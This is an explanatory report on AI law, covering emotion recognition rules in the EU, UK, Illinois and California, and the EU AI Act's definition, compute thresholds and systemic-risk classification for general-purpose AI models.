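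A newer amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act covers more of working life. Since January 2026, employers have had to notify workers when they use AI in decisions on matters such as hiring, promotion, discipline or the terms of employment, and they may not use AI in ways that discriminate against protected groups. The amendment applies to any kind of input, so if the Chicago call centre uses mood scores to decide who gets promoted, it has to tell its staff, even if the scores come entirely from chat messages.

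The state's biometric privacy law also requires the call centre to get a written release if the webcam software makes a scan of face geometry that can identify the employee, or if the voice software makes a voiceprint. Software that measures only pitch and volume probably makes no voiceprint.

### California regulates the inference and the decision

California's definition of biometric data depends on identification, so a mood score will usually fall outside it. But the state's Consumer Privacy Act defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone's characteristics, such as "psychological trends" and "attitudes". The Act also protects employees of the larger businesses it covers, so an employee's mood profile is itself personal information, and she can ask to see it.

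The state's privacy regulator has added regulations on automated decisions. They took effect in January 2026, but the main duties for existing systems start on 1 January 2027. They cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making about matters such as pay, promotion, dismissal or the assignment of work. When employers use such technology, employees get advance notice, a right to an explanation and in some cases a right to opt out. These duties do not apply if a manager understands the mood score, considers other information and has the authority to decide differently, so an employer could take its software outside the definition by adding such a manager. The regulator wants this result if the review is real, but outsiders would find it hard to check whether the manager ever disagrees with the software.

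The same regulations require a risk assessment from businesses that use personal information to train emotion recognition technology, and from employers who systematically observe workers to infer things like their performance, behaviour or mental health. Regular webcam or voice monitoring seems to qualify as systematic observation. Chat monitoring is less certain to qualify, because the regulations' examples are mostly about recording and tracking people.

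California's civil rights regulations on employment discrimination, in force since October 2025, give "facial expression, word choice, and/or voice in online interviews" as examples of what an automated-decision system might analyse. The list treats word choice and facial expression alike, unlike the EU's definition of emotion recognition. The regulations allow such analysis, but an employer may be liable if, for instance, the software marks down applicants whose disability affects their facial expressions.

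### The call-centre tool in four places

The table applies if the call centre scores its own staff, has no medical or safety reason for doing so, and uses the scores in decisions about pay or promotion. It covers only the rules described above.

| Input | EU | UK | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webcam | Banned | Ordinary data protection duties, stricter if the score reveals health | Notice to staff, plus a written release if the software makes a face scan that can identify them | Personal information; risk assessment likely; further rights if the score effectively decides |
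| Voice | Banned | Same as webcam | Notice to staff, plus a written release if the software makes a voiceprint | Same as webcam |
| Chat text | Outside the ban, but probably high-risk | Same duties, though the regulator's "high bar" may not extend to text | Notice to staff | Same as webcam, but the risk assessment is less certain |

A vendor that switched from voice to text would fall outside the EU ban. The switch would change much less in the other three places, because most of the duties there depend on what the employer learns about people or does with the scores.

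### Rules tied to a setting and rules tied to an input

A rule tied to a setting can cover inputs its drafters never considered. The Illinois therapy law applies to a client's typed messages whether or not typing counts as biometric, and it would also apply to a sensor that hasn't been invented yet. But the law protects the client only in therapy. It doesn't cover her messages to a friend, a bank or a companion app, however much they reveal about her state of mind.

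The EU's high-risk category for emotion recognition depends instead on the use of biometric data. It therefore covers a bank that analyses callers' voices and a video game that analyses players' faces, without legislators having to list banks or games. It does not cover the therapist's text tool. The Commission reads the EU workplace ban as requiring both a workplace setting and biometric data, so the ban is narrower than a rule with only one of those conditions.

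Licensed counsellors providing therapy on a crisis line in Illinois could not let software detect callers' distress, whether the callers phoned or typed. In the EU, the same software would be high-risk for phone calls, but no special emotion recognition rules would apply to typed conversations. If managers used it to score the counsellors' own voices, the EU ban would apply. The Illinois ban might too, because it does not specify whose emotions the software may not detect, although legislators wrote it to protect people seeking therapy.

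## What counts as a general-purpose AI model in the EU

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models applies according to what a model can do, regardless of who uses it or for what purpose, whereas the emotion recognition rules depend on where someone uses the software or what data it works from.

A company in Lyon that trains a language model and sells access to it may fall under the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models. If it does, it has to document the model for regulators and for businesses that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Whether the chapter applies depends on the definition in Article 3(63) and on guidelines that express part of that definition as a number.

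### From the 2021 proposal to the 2024 text

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models. It sorted AI by risk, into unacceptable, high and limited. A language model fits badly into that scheme because the same model can write a birthday poem or rank job applicants, and its developer may not know how it will be used. After OpenAI released ChatGPT during the negotiations, the Council, which represents national governments, and the Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models. The Parliament gives OpenAI's GPTs, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models as examples of what the chapter covers.

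### Article 3(63), phrase by phrase

The definition begins with "an AI model", a term the Act does not define on its own. Sun and colleagues find that many rulebooks likewise define subtypes of model without clearly defining the base term.

The definition continues with "including where" the model is trained on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale". Self-supervision means learning from unlabelled data, for instance by predicting the next word of a text. The word "including" makes this an example, so a developer can't avoid the definition by switching to another training method.

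The definition mainly requires that a model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Article 3(63) doesn't specify how much generality is significant, how well a model must do a task to be competent at it, or where one task ends and another begins. If the Lyon company trains its model on insurance documents, the model may draft letters, summarise claims, translate policies and answer customers' questions. Those could count as four tasks or as the single task of handling insurance text.

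Developers must also be able to integrate the model into "a variety of downstream systems or applications". This condition excludes very few models, since even one that only transcribes speech could go into phones, cars and courtrooms. The definition applies "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", so it covers both models that customers download and models they use over the internet. It leaves out unreleased models still in research, development or prototyping.

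Under recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, should count as general. Recital 99 calls large generative models a typical example of a general-purpose AI model. But the European Commission acknowledged in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) that the lawmakers didn't specify what a large amount of data is.

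Specialising a model doesn't reliably take it outside the definition either. In an earlier Q&A, the European Commission took the view that a model limited to one medium, such as text or images, can have significant generality if the medium is flexible enough. It also took the view that a model can have significant generality even if its developer has tuned it to be especially good at one task. The insurance model might therefore count as general-purpose even if the company sells it only for insurance.

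An alternative is to test models directly. Sun and colleagues describe a framework by Burden and others for judging generality from four groups of abilities, including comprehension, abstraction and logical reasoning. This would measure something much closer to the definition in Article 3(63). In the consultation paper, however, the European Commission considered benchmarks "still too immature" to be reliable criteria, and wanted something that small companies could check easily. It may consider benchmarks later.

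### The number in the guidelines

Under the "indicative criterion" in the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Language can be written or spoken, and text includes computer code.

The Commission uses training compute because recital 98 refers to both the number of parameters and the amount of data. Compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so one threshold can replace two. The Commission chose 10^23 because it considers this amount typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data.

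The Commission singled out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and in its view no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. It accepts that image and video models usually have a narrower range, but includes them because they can produce many kinds of images and video, and it considers that flexibility enough to serve many distinct tasks.

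That last step is debatable, because drawing a cat and drawing a floor plan could count as different tasks or as the single task of generating images. The Commission takes the first view of images, but one of its examples treats generating music as a narrow set of tasks, even though a funeral march and an advertising jingle also serve different purposes. The Act's wording doesn't explain the difference, since Recital 99 mentions audio alongside images and video.

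### Why the threshold rose tenfold

In April 2025 the European Commission had proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP. The proposal was a "Preliminary Approach" in a consultation paper rather than a draft of the guidelines, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The Commission based the figure on four unnamed models with between 1 and 3.8 billion parameters, whose training compute varied fortyfold, from 3 × 10^21 to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

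In a footnote to the final guidelines, the European Commission explains that academic groups or non-profits had trained several of the earlier examples only for research, so it decided that these did not represent the models the Act should cover. The new list has eight models. Only one clearly took fewer than 10^23 floating-point operations to train, and the one that took the most, a language model with a billion parameters, took 6.5 × 10^23.

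This reason is only partly convincing. Leaving out academic models makes sense if the aim is to spare universities paperwork, and the Act has a separate exception for research before release. But who trained a model, and why, does not affect how many tasks it can do. The change also shows how much the threshold depends on the choice of examples. Developers now train small models on far more data than they used to, so if "typical" keeps its meaning, the threshold will have to keep rising.

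The April paper proposed a rebuttable presumption: a text or image model above the threshold would count as general-purpose, and one below it would not, unless evidence showed otherwise. The final version also changed this, replacing the presumption with an indicative criterion and a case-by-case assessment.

### Which models exceed 10^23

The table uses the 6 × N × D estimate for dense language models.

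| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^23? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3 trillion | 1.8 × 10^22 | No |
| 1 billion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10^23 | Barely |
| 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | No |
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | Yes |

The models with 7 and 8 billion parameters are almost the same size, but the larger one took more than eight times as much computation to train, because it processed far more text. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on another 400 billion tokens would put it over the threshold.

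That model is also close enough to the threshold for estimation errors to matter. The Commission allows an error margin of 30% of the reported estimate, so a provider that reports 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP could have used 1.09 × 10^23, which is above the threshold.

By the standards of large AI companies, 10^23 floating-point operations is not much computation. Training one model on the European Commission's list took 6.5 × 10^23 operations, which required 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At the same rate, a hundred of these chips would reach 10^23 in about 24 days. The threshold for models with systemic risk, which face stricter rules, is a hundred times higher.

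A developer could try to avoid the rules by stopping a training run just below 10^23 floating-point operations, although there is no solid evidence that anyone has. This would not reliably work, because a model below the threshold can still count as general-purpose, just as some models above it do not.

### Exceptions in both directions

The European Commission calls the criterion "not an absolute rule" in its FAQ. In exceptional cases, a model above the threshold is not general-purpose because it lacks significant generality or can't competently perform a wide range of tasks. A model below the threshold can also, exceptionally, be general-purpose if it has both significant generality and that competence.

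The Commission had little choice but to allow exceptions, since guidelines can't change the definition that lawmakers adopted. But the exceptions rely on the same vague words that the number was meant to replace. A developer of an ordinary chatbot trained with 10^24 FLOP now has a clear answer, while the Lyon company, whose insurance model used 9 × 10^22, still has to decide whether its model is unusually general for its size.

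The European Commission illustrates the exceptions with a list of examples, most of them at 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold.

| Model trained with 10^24 FLOP | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on broad text from the internet | Yes | Likely |
| Speech transcription | Yes, because it generates text | No, if it can only transcribe |
| Reading text aloud | Yes, because it generates speech | No, if it can do little else |
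| Music from text prompts | Yes, because sung lyrics count as speech | No, if it can only make music |
| Chess or video games | No | No |
| Weather patterns | No | No |

The Commission also excludes models that only make sound effects, sharpen images or fill in damaged parts of pictures. It says an image-sharpening model meets its criterion because it generates images, but the criterion requires turning text into images. This reasoning may be left over from the April paper, which used the same example under a broader test covering any image generation. The model is excluded whether or not it meets the criterion.

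Each of these exclusions applies only to a model that can do just one kind of thing. A transcription model built from scratch is outside the definition. If a company instead tuned a broad language model to transcribe speech, the model could probably still write essays and translate, so it would remain general-purpose. Offering the model only through a transcription app wouldn't change that, because the definition applies to the model and not to the product around it. When a provider builds its own model into its own app and sells the app in the EU, the Commission treats the model as placed on the market too.

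The design of software agents, which carry out tasks by operating other programs, doesn't exempt them from the AI Act either. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk explains that the Act has no separate category for them. An agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and also count as an AI system.

Models that generate only code are harder to classify. In April, the European Commission used such a model as an example of one that could fall outside the definition of a general-purpose model, because coding was a narrow set of tasks. The final guidelines drop that example and include code in the definition of text. A developer can still argue that its coding model is narrow, but can no longer cite the Commission's example, which was the best support for the argument. The argument was never very strong, because code can control almost anything a computer does.

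### A gap for music generators

The music example leaves a gap in the Act's copyright duties. The Commission explains these duties by pointing out that developers often train general-purpose models on vast amounts of data, which may include protected works. A music generator trained on commercial recordings raises the same concern, perhaps more sharply than a chatbot does. Yet on the Commission's reading, the Act's chapter on general-purpose models doesn't require the generator's developer to adopt a copyright policy or publish a summary of the training content. Ordinary copyright law still applies, but musicians would find it harder to learn whether a developer had used their songs.

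A similar problem affects the documentation duties. A hospital software company that builds on a transcription model needs to know the model's limits just as much as one that builds on a chatbot. But because the transcription model isn't general-purpose, its developer has no duty under this chapter to tell the company about those limits.

The Commission had little choice about excluding narrow models, because Article 3(63) of the AI Act requires a general-purpose model to be able to perform a wide range of tasks. Lawmakers applied the copyright duties only to general-purpose models, although narrow models can also copy protected work. The rules may also cover some models unnecessarily. A small company that trains a modest text model entirely on its own documents can cross the threshold of 10^23 floating-point operations and have to write a copyright policy, even though it has little copyright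 risk.

### What counts as training compute

The European Commission has providers count compute in two ways. For the 10^23 criterion, they count only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". To determine whether a model has systemic risk, they use a cumulative count that generally includes all compute contributing to the model's capabilities.

The cumulative count includes the initial large training run and later fine-tuning. It also includes generating artificial training data, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 sample answers and trains on the best ten, the computation used to generate all 100 counts. When a developer merges existing models or starts from another model's parameters, the computation that went into those models also counts.

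Several things stay out of even the wider count:

- testing a finished model, including attempts to make it misbehave
- research whose only benefit is what the staff learned from it
- failed experiments with artificial data
- training separate models that score the main model's answers
- training a larger "parent" model whose outputs a smaller model learns from

Every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision. Developers often save time and money by using less precise arithmetic, which chips can do faster, but this doesn't lower the count.

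Excluding parent models matters most for the 10^23 criterion. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. If a model with 3 billion parameters learns from 2 trillion tokens written by a much larger parent model, its own training takes about 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, well below the threshold. The parent model's training doesn't count, and under the narrower count, the compute used to generate the tokens apparently doesn't either. The small model may still have gained many of the parent model's abilities.

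Developers could therefore use distillation to redesign a model so that it falls below the threshold, though they also have a commercial reason to distill, since small models are cheaper to run. A distilled model that can competently do a wide range of tasks should still meet the definition under the exception for models below the threshold. Applying that exception requires someone to examine what the model can do, which the compute criterion was supposed to make unnecessary.

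It is also unclear how the narrower count applies to reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and then learns from the ones that score well. The computation used to adjust the parameters clearly counts, but a provider could argue that the computation used to produce the answers contributes only indirectly.

### When changing someone else's model creates duties

Many companies train an existing model further on their own data. Under Recital 97, this can produce a new model, but the Act doesn't say when the company that made the changes becomes a provider with its own duties. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm analysis, describes the guidelines as an attempt to fill this gap.

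The European Commission considers whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The 8-billion-parameter model in the table took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so the limit for modifying it is 2.4 × 10^23. A company that trains it further on 50 billion tokens of medical text uses 2.4 × 10^21, a hundredth of the limit. It can put the result in a chatbot under its own brand without becoming the provider of a general-purpose model. It would still be the provider of an AI system, as CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains in a similar example.

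If a company crosses the limit, its duties cover only the modification. It must document what it changed and summarise the new training data, but it doesn't have to redo the original developer's documentation. However, if the modified model is one with systemic risk, the company must meet all the duties for that class.

The limit rises with the size of the original:

| Original model's training compute (FLOP) | Limit for a modifier (FLOP) |
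|---|---|
| 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 7.2 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^23 |
| 9 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 |

A company could modify one of the largest general-purpose models using almost thirty times the compute at which a new language model counts as general-purpose, and still have no duties as a model provider, whereas a start-up that trained its own small language model with 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP would have all of those duties.

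The Commission defends the relative limit by pointing out that each token costs more computation in a larger model. With N parameters, D₀ original tokens and D₁ new ones, and all parameters in training, the modification exceeds the limit when:

6 × N × D₁ > ⅓ × 6 × N × D₀

Model size cancels out, leaving D₁ > D₀ / 3. In effect, the company becomes a provider if it trains the model on more than a third as much data as the original developer did. A fixed compute limit would allow much more new data for small models than for large ones.

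This is a reasonable estimate of how much a model has changed, but it works less well for the copyright duties, which are about the training data. A company could train the 8-billion model on 4.9 trillion new tokens without publishing a summary of them. That is more than twice the entire training data of the 7-billion model in the earlier table.

Conversely, a small amount of training can sometimes change a model's behaviour a great deal, for example by removing its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The guidelines could cover this, because their actual test is a "significant change" and compute is only an indication of one. The European Commission's FAQ is less flexible. It states that those who modify a model become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. Companies will probably rely on the FAQ's version because they can calculate it, unlike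 a "significant change".

### Unknown originals and repeated changes

If a modifier can neither find out nor estimate how much compute the original developer used, the European Commission sets the limit at a third of the relevant threshold instead. For an original model without systemic risk, that is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this would cut the limit to about a seventh of its normal level. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore leave customers who modify its model with a stricter limit.

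The European Commission's April paper proposed fixed limits for everyone, of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for ordinary models. The final limit for the 8-billion model is more than seventy times higher. The paper also proposed that anyone whose modification pushed a model's combined compute past the systemic risk threshold should take on the stricter duties. The final guidelines contain no such rule. Someone who added 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10^24 would push the total past that threshold but use less than a third of the original compute. The Commission could still argue that the change in risk was significant.

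The guidelines don't address what happens when several companies modify a model in turn, each staying below the one-third threshold. If each change counts separately, the final model could differ greatly from the original without any of these companies becoming a provider.

The one-third limit doesn't apply to the original developer. If a provider changes its model after the large training run starts, or has someone else change it on its behalf, the Commission still treats it as the same model. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's online service, it may be unclear which of them made the modification. The Commission suggests that control over the model's parameters may be an important factor.

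In artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, a group of companies that began preparing for the Act early complain that it only vaguely describes a "substantial modification". That term applies to AI systems, while the one-third criterion applies to models, so a company that fine-tunes a model and builds it into a product may have to consider both.

### Open-source models are still covered

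A general-purpose AI model released as open source still meets the definition in Article 3(63). Its provider is exempt from the documentation duties and, if based outside the EU, from the duty to appoint a representative there. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk.

The licence has to let anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model, and the provider must publish the parameters and explain the model's architecture and use. The European Commission excludes licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, and those that require extra permission once a product exceeds a certain number of users. A provider could therefore qualify by rewriting its licence, without changing the model.

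### The guidelines since July 2025

The official page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) lists only the text published on 18 July 2025, so the Commission does not appear to have revised the guidelines in 2026. It has promised to review them when experience or technology makes it necessary.

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has explained its approach in a separate set of answers to common questions. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Office had mostly relied on technical discussions with companies and expected to use its formal powers when discussions were not enough. It sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after those powers took effect,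 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### How other jurisdictions define such models

Most other jurisdictions have not tried to define generality. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and nineteen countries, including the UK, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. It excludes the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models.

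Of 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and proposals that deal with general-purpose AI or its risks, 59 (58 percent) don't define it. The share is higher in binding law, where 15 of 20 instruments impose obligations without defining general-purpose AI. Guidance and strategy documents define it more often, although their wording matters less.

The other 42 instruments contain 52 definitions. Just over two thirds of these describe breadth by listing types of content, such as text, images or audio, and don't mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks. Eighteen simply define generative AI by what it produces. Only the EU and South Korea also use a capability threshold and let an authority designate particular models.

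The EU is the only jurisdiction whose definitions cover all six features that Schwab and colleagues looked for, including scale, range of tasks and use as a foundation for other systems. This is partly because they drew the features in part from the AI Act, as they acknowledge.

A definition based on outputs is easier to apply than one based on generality, because a developer knows whether its model produces pictures. It also covers narrow models. If the listed outputs include audio, the definition would cover the music generator that falls outside the EU's chapter on general-purpose models. The EU's law defines these models by their generality, but the Commission's criterion also depends on what a model can generate.

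## The EU's compute threshold for models with systemic risk

The AI Act puts the most capable general-purpose models in a class with stricter rules, called general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Their providers must evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The legal test for this class is what the model can do, and a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of compute is presumed to meet it.

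### High-impact capabilities

The European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the Act as amended to July 2026, classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", evaluated with appropriate technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models".

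The test for high-impact capabilities does not refer to a fixed level, according to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, so the level a model must reach rises as the best models improve. GPT-4 was among the most advanced models when OpenAI released it in 2023, but a new model with the same abilities would not be today. The Act would still presume that the new model had high-impact capabilities if its developer trained it with as much compute as GPT-4 probably took.

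The presumption comes from Article 51(2). Recital 111 describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" at the time the Act took effect. Lawmakers expected the European Commission to adjust the threshold and add benchmarks. The threshold has not changed so far, although some EU governments and experts want it updated.

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission when its model meets the capability test. Because there are no official benchmarks for that test, whether a provider must notify depends mostly on the compute threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, the duty currently applies only when a model crosses the threshold or when a provider makes a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. Suppose a developer matched the world's best models using 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. On the wording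 of Article 51, its model would be in the stricter class immediately, but under the guidelines the developer would not have to notify the Commission.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expected the threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests. The EU's AI Office lacks the resources to evaluate every general-purpose model, but it can use the threshold to decide which ones to examine.

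### Calculating the compute of Llama 3.1 405B

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the standard estimate for dense models gives:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large models, arrives at the same figure, which is almost four times the threshold. The training run would have passed 10^25 FLOP after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through. The smaller Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so it falls below the threshold even though it was trained on nearly as much text.

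A model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, like Llama 3.1 405B, is in the EU's class but outside South Korea's.

### Notifying the Commission before training

A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the requirement, or after it becomes known that the model will. This is usually known in advance because, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains, training a general-purpose model takes considerable planning, and developers allocate the compute beforehand.

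The European Commission expects providers to estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run begins. A company planning a model like Llama 3.1 405B today would have to notify the Commission before training began. A company whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep checking the model's actual and expected compute throughout its life, because later fine-tuning also counts.

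The notification must give the compute to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the provider estimated it. The estimate may not be accurate to two figures, since the Commission accepts an error of 30%.

### Contesting the classification

A provider can argue in its notification that the model should, exceptionally, not be classified as having systemic risk. According to the European Commission, the provider must supply the evidence, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The evidence should include benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model isn't finished. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold.

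The provider's duties continue while it contests the classification. Before rejecting the provider's arguments, the Commission must send a draft decision and let the provider respond. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. Even then, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later.

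A provider can't get its model out of the systemic-risk class by pointing to its safeguards. The Commission holds that a model trained to refuse dangerous requests still poses systemic risks, which the provider has to keep managing. This seems right, since a modest amount of further training can sometimes remove the refusals.

Developers have little room to argue that a model has high-impact capabilities but poses no systemic risk. Article 52 allows that argument if it rests on the model's "specific characteristics", but the guidelines give no example of one that would succeed. A developer is more likely to succeed by showing that the model isn't among the most advanced. One that trains a model with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in late 2026 ought to have a good case, since Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok-3 had already used about thirty times as much by early 2025.

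Providers of older models have a harder time contesting the classification. A provider has to submit its arguments with the notification, and the Commission compares the model with the best ones at that time. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets a provider request reassessment later only if the Commission designated the model under the criteria described below. It provides no similar procedure for a model that was classified because it crossed the threshold and has since fallen far behind. The provider could argue that such a model no longer meets the capability test, but the Act doesn't say how or when the Commission would have to answer.

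### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute (reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*).

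Those criteria won't do much to identify a capable model below the threshold, because compute is roughly the product of the parameters and the data. Recital 111 mentions more useful criteria, including the number of business and individual users, the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use. Under this recital, a model can also present systemic risk because of its reach, so the Commission could consider designating a mediocre model that a hundred million Europeans use every day. The Commission's research centre has published an outside study of this idea, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025).

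When the Commission designates a model on these criteria, the provider's duties begin once the Commission informs it. The provider can ask for reassessment after six months, but only with objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision.

The Commission can also designate a model if its provider was required to notify the Commission about it and did not. The duties then apply from when the model first met the capability test, and the Commission may fine the provider. The maximum fine is the usual 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

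### How many models exceed 10^25 FLOP

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. The Commission doesn't appear to have published the list yet, so the available counts come from outside researchers.

By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that were probably trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It does not seem to have published a newer total. Its researchers looked through releases from the leading companies, benchmark leaderboards and the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. They did not count fine-tuned versions separately.

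Many developers don't disclose how much compute they used. For some of their models, Epoch estimated compute from benchmark scores. When tested on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch rates only nine of its 33 entries as high-precision. It also lists 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but can't confidently rule out.

The number of models in the EU's class could be higher or lower than 33. Some of the 33 may never have been offered in the EU, and a provider may have persuaded the Commission to exempt one. Companies may also have models they haven't disclosed.

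Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. They reached this range in four steps:

1. They projected the total compute used for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This figure combines a published forecast of 3.4 with a historical growth rate of 6.3, and they gave the forecast three times as much weight.
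2. They assumed that developers would spend 40% of this compute on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. The rest would go to running models, research experiments and other uses.
3. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes, using the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In those years, models ten times as large received roughly ten times as much compute in total.
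4. They assumed that the largest training run each year would use between 5% and 50% of the training compute, and ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

The table shows the forecast for the cumulative number of models. The forecast put a 90% chance on the true number lying between the low and high figures.

| End of year | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
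| 2024 | 18 | 23 | 27 |
| 2025 | 32 | 45 | 64 |
| 2026 | 51 | 77 | 119 |
| 2027 | 76 | 117 | 201 |
| 2028 | 103 | 165 | 306 |

The forecast looks plausible so far, but there is little to check it against. Epoch's count of 33 had already passed the low forecast for the end of 2025 with about half the year left. If all 22 doubtful models were above the threshold, the total would have been 55, more than the median forecast. There is no comparable count for 2026, but in April Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months. That would fit the median forecast, which implies 32 new models during 2026.

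Kumar and Manning also tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and the true numbers all fell within its ranges. This is limited support, because they had used data from the same years to build the method. They warn that their median figures are probably too low, since Epoch's database includes only notable models, such as those that are widely used or were expensive to train.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median forecast of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Kumar and Manning's median for the same threshold is 24 at the end of 2026. The two forecasts rely on much of the same data, so their agreement is only modest evidence that either is right.

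### Is the growing coverage overreach?

Much of this growth will probably come from models that don't fit the Act's own definition of the class. Lawmakers created it for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and 165 models can't all do that. Kumar and Manning considered an alternative threshold that rises with the largest training run so far, covering any model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. It would cover about 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend.

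The best argument for the wider coverage is that a model doesn't become safer when somebody releases a better one. If a model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen in 2025, it can still do so in 2028. A threshold that rose with the frontier would exempt new models with the same ability from the strictest duties, while better chips and training methods allowed more companies to build them.

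This is a good argument about safety, but it fits poorly with the Act, which defines systemic risk as "specific to" high-impact capabilities and defines those capabilities relative to the most advanced models. Anyone who thinks the danger depends on a model's absolute abilities should object to that definition. The fixed threshold happens to give some of the protection they want, at least until the Commission raises it or providers start successfully contesting their classification.

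The duties are also easier to justify for companies that can afford them. Anthropic's chief executive has said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch estimates its training compute at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. At that rate, reaching the threshold would have cost about ten million dollars, and a company with that budget can probably pay for a risk assessment. But the price of compute keeps falling, so smaller developers will reach the threshold and the Commission will have more developers to supervise. Kumar and Manning suggest either lighter duties for the less risky models or a narrower class of covered models.

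Video generators are a more doubtful case today. Epoch thinks that OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3 probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP. If they count as general-purpose, as the Commission's guidelines suggest, the Act presumes that they have high-impact capabilities, although they can't write software or plan a cyberattack. Convincing fake videos may themselves be a systemic risk. But the Act doesn't specify whether to compare a video generator with other video generators or with the most advanced models of any kind, which could decide whether it counts as a model with systemic risk.

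### Why compute is an imperfect measure of capability

Training compute became a popular measure because of "scaling laws". As Caputo explains, researchers found that a model's prediction errors fall at a fairly steady rate as developers add compute and data. Better predictions tend to bring better performance on practical tasks, so developers could forecast roughly how good a model would be before they trained it, and regulators could use the same relationship.

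As training methods improve, a newer model may need less compute to reach the same level of capability. In Epoch's tests of its method for estimating training compute from benchmark scores, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, although it was trained with only 7.9 × 10^24. DeepSeek-V2's scores suggested more than four times the compute it had used. Some of these differences may reflect the benchmarks rather than the models' general ability, but a fixed threshold will miss increasingly capable models as training becomes more efficient.

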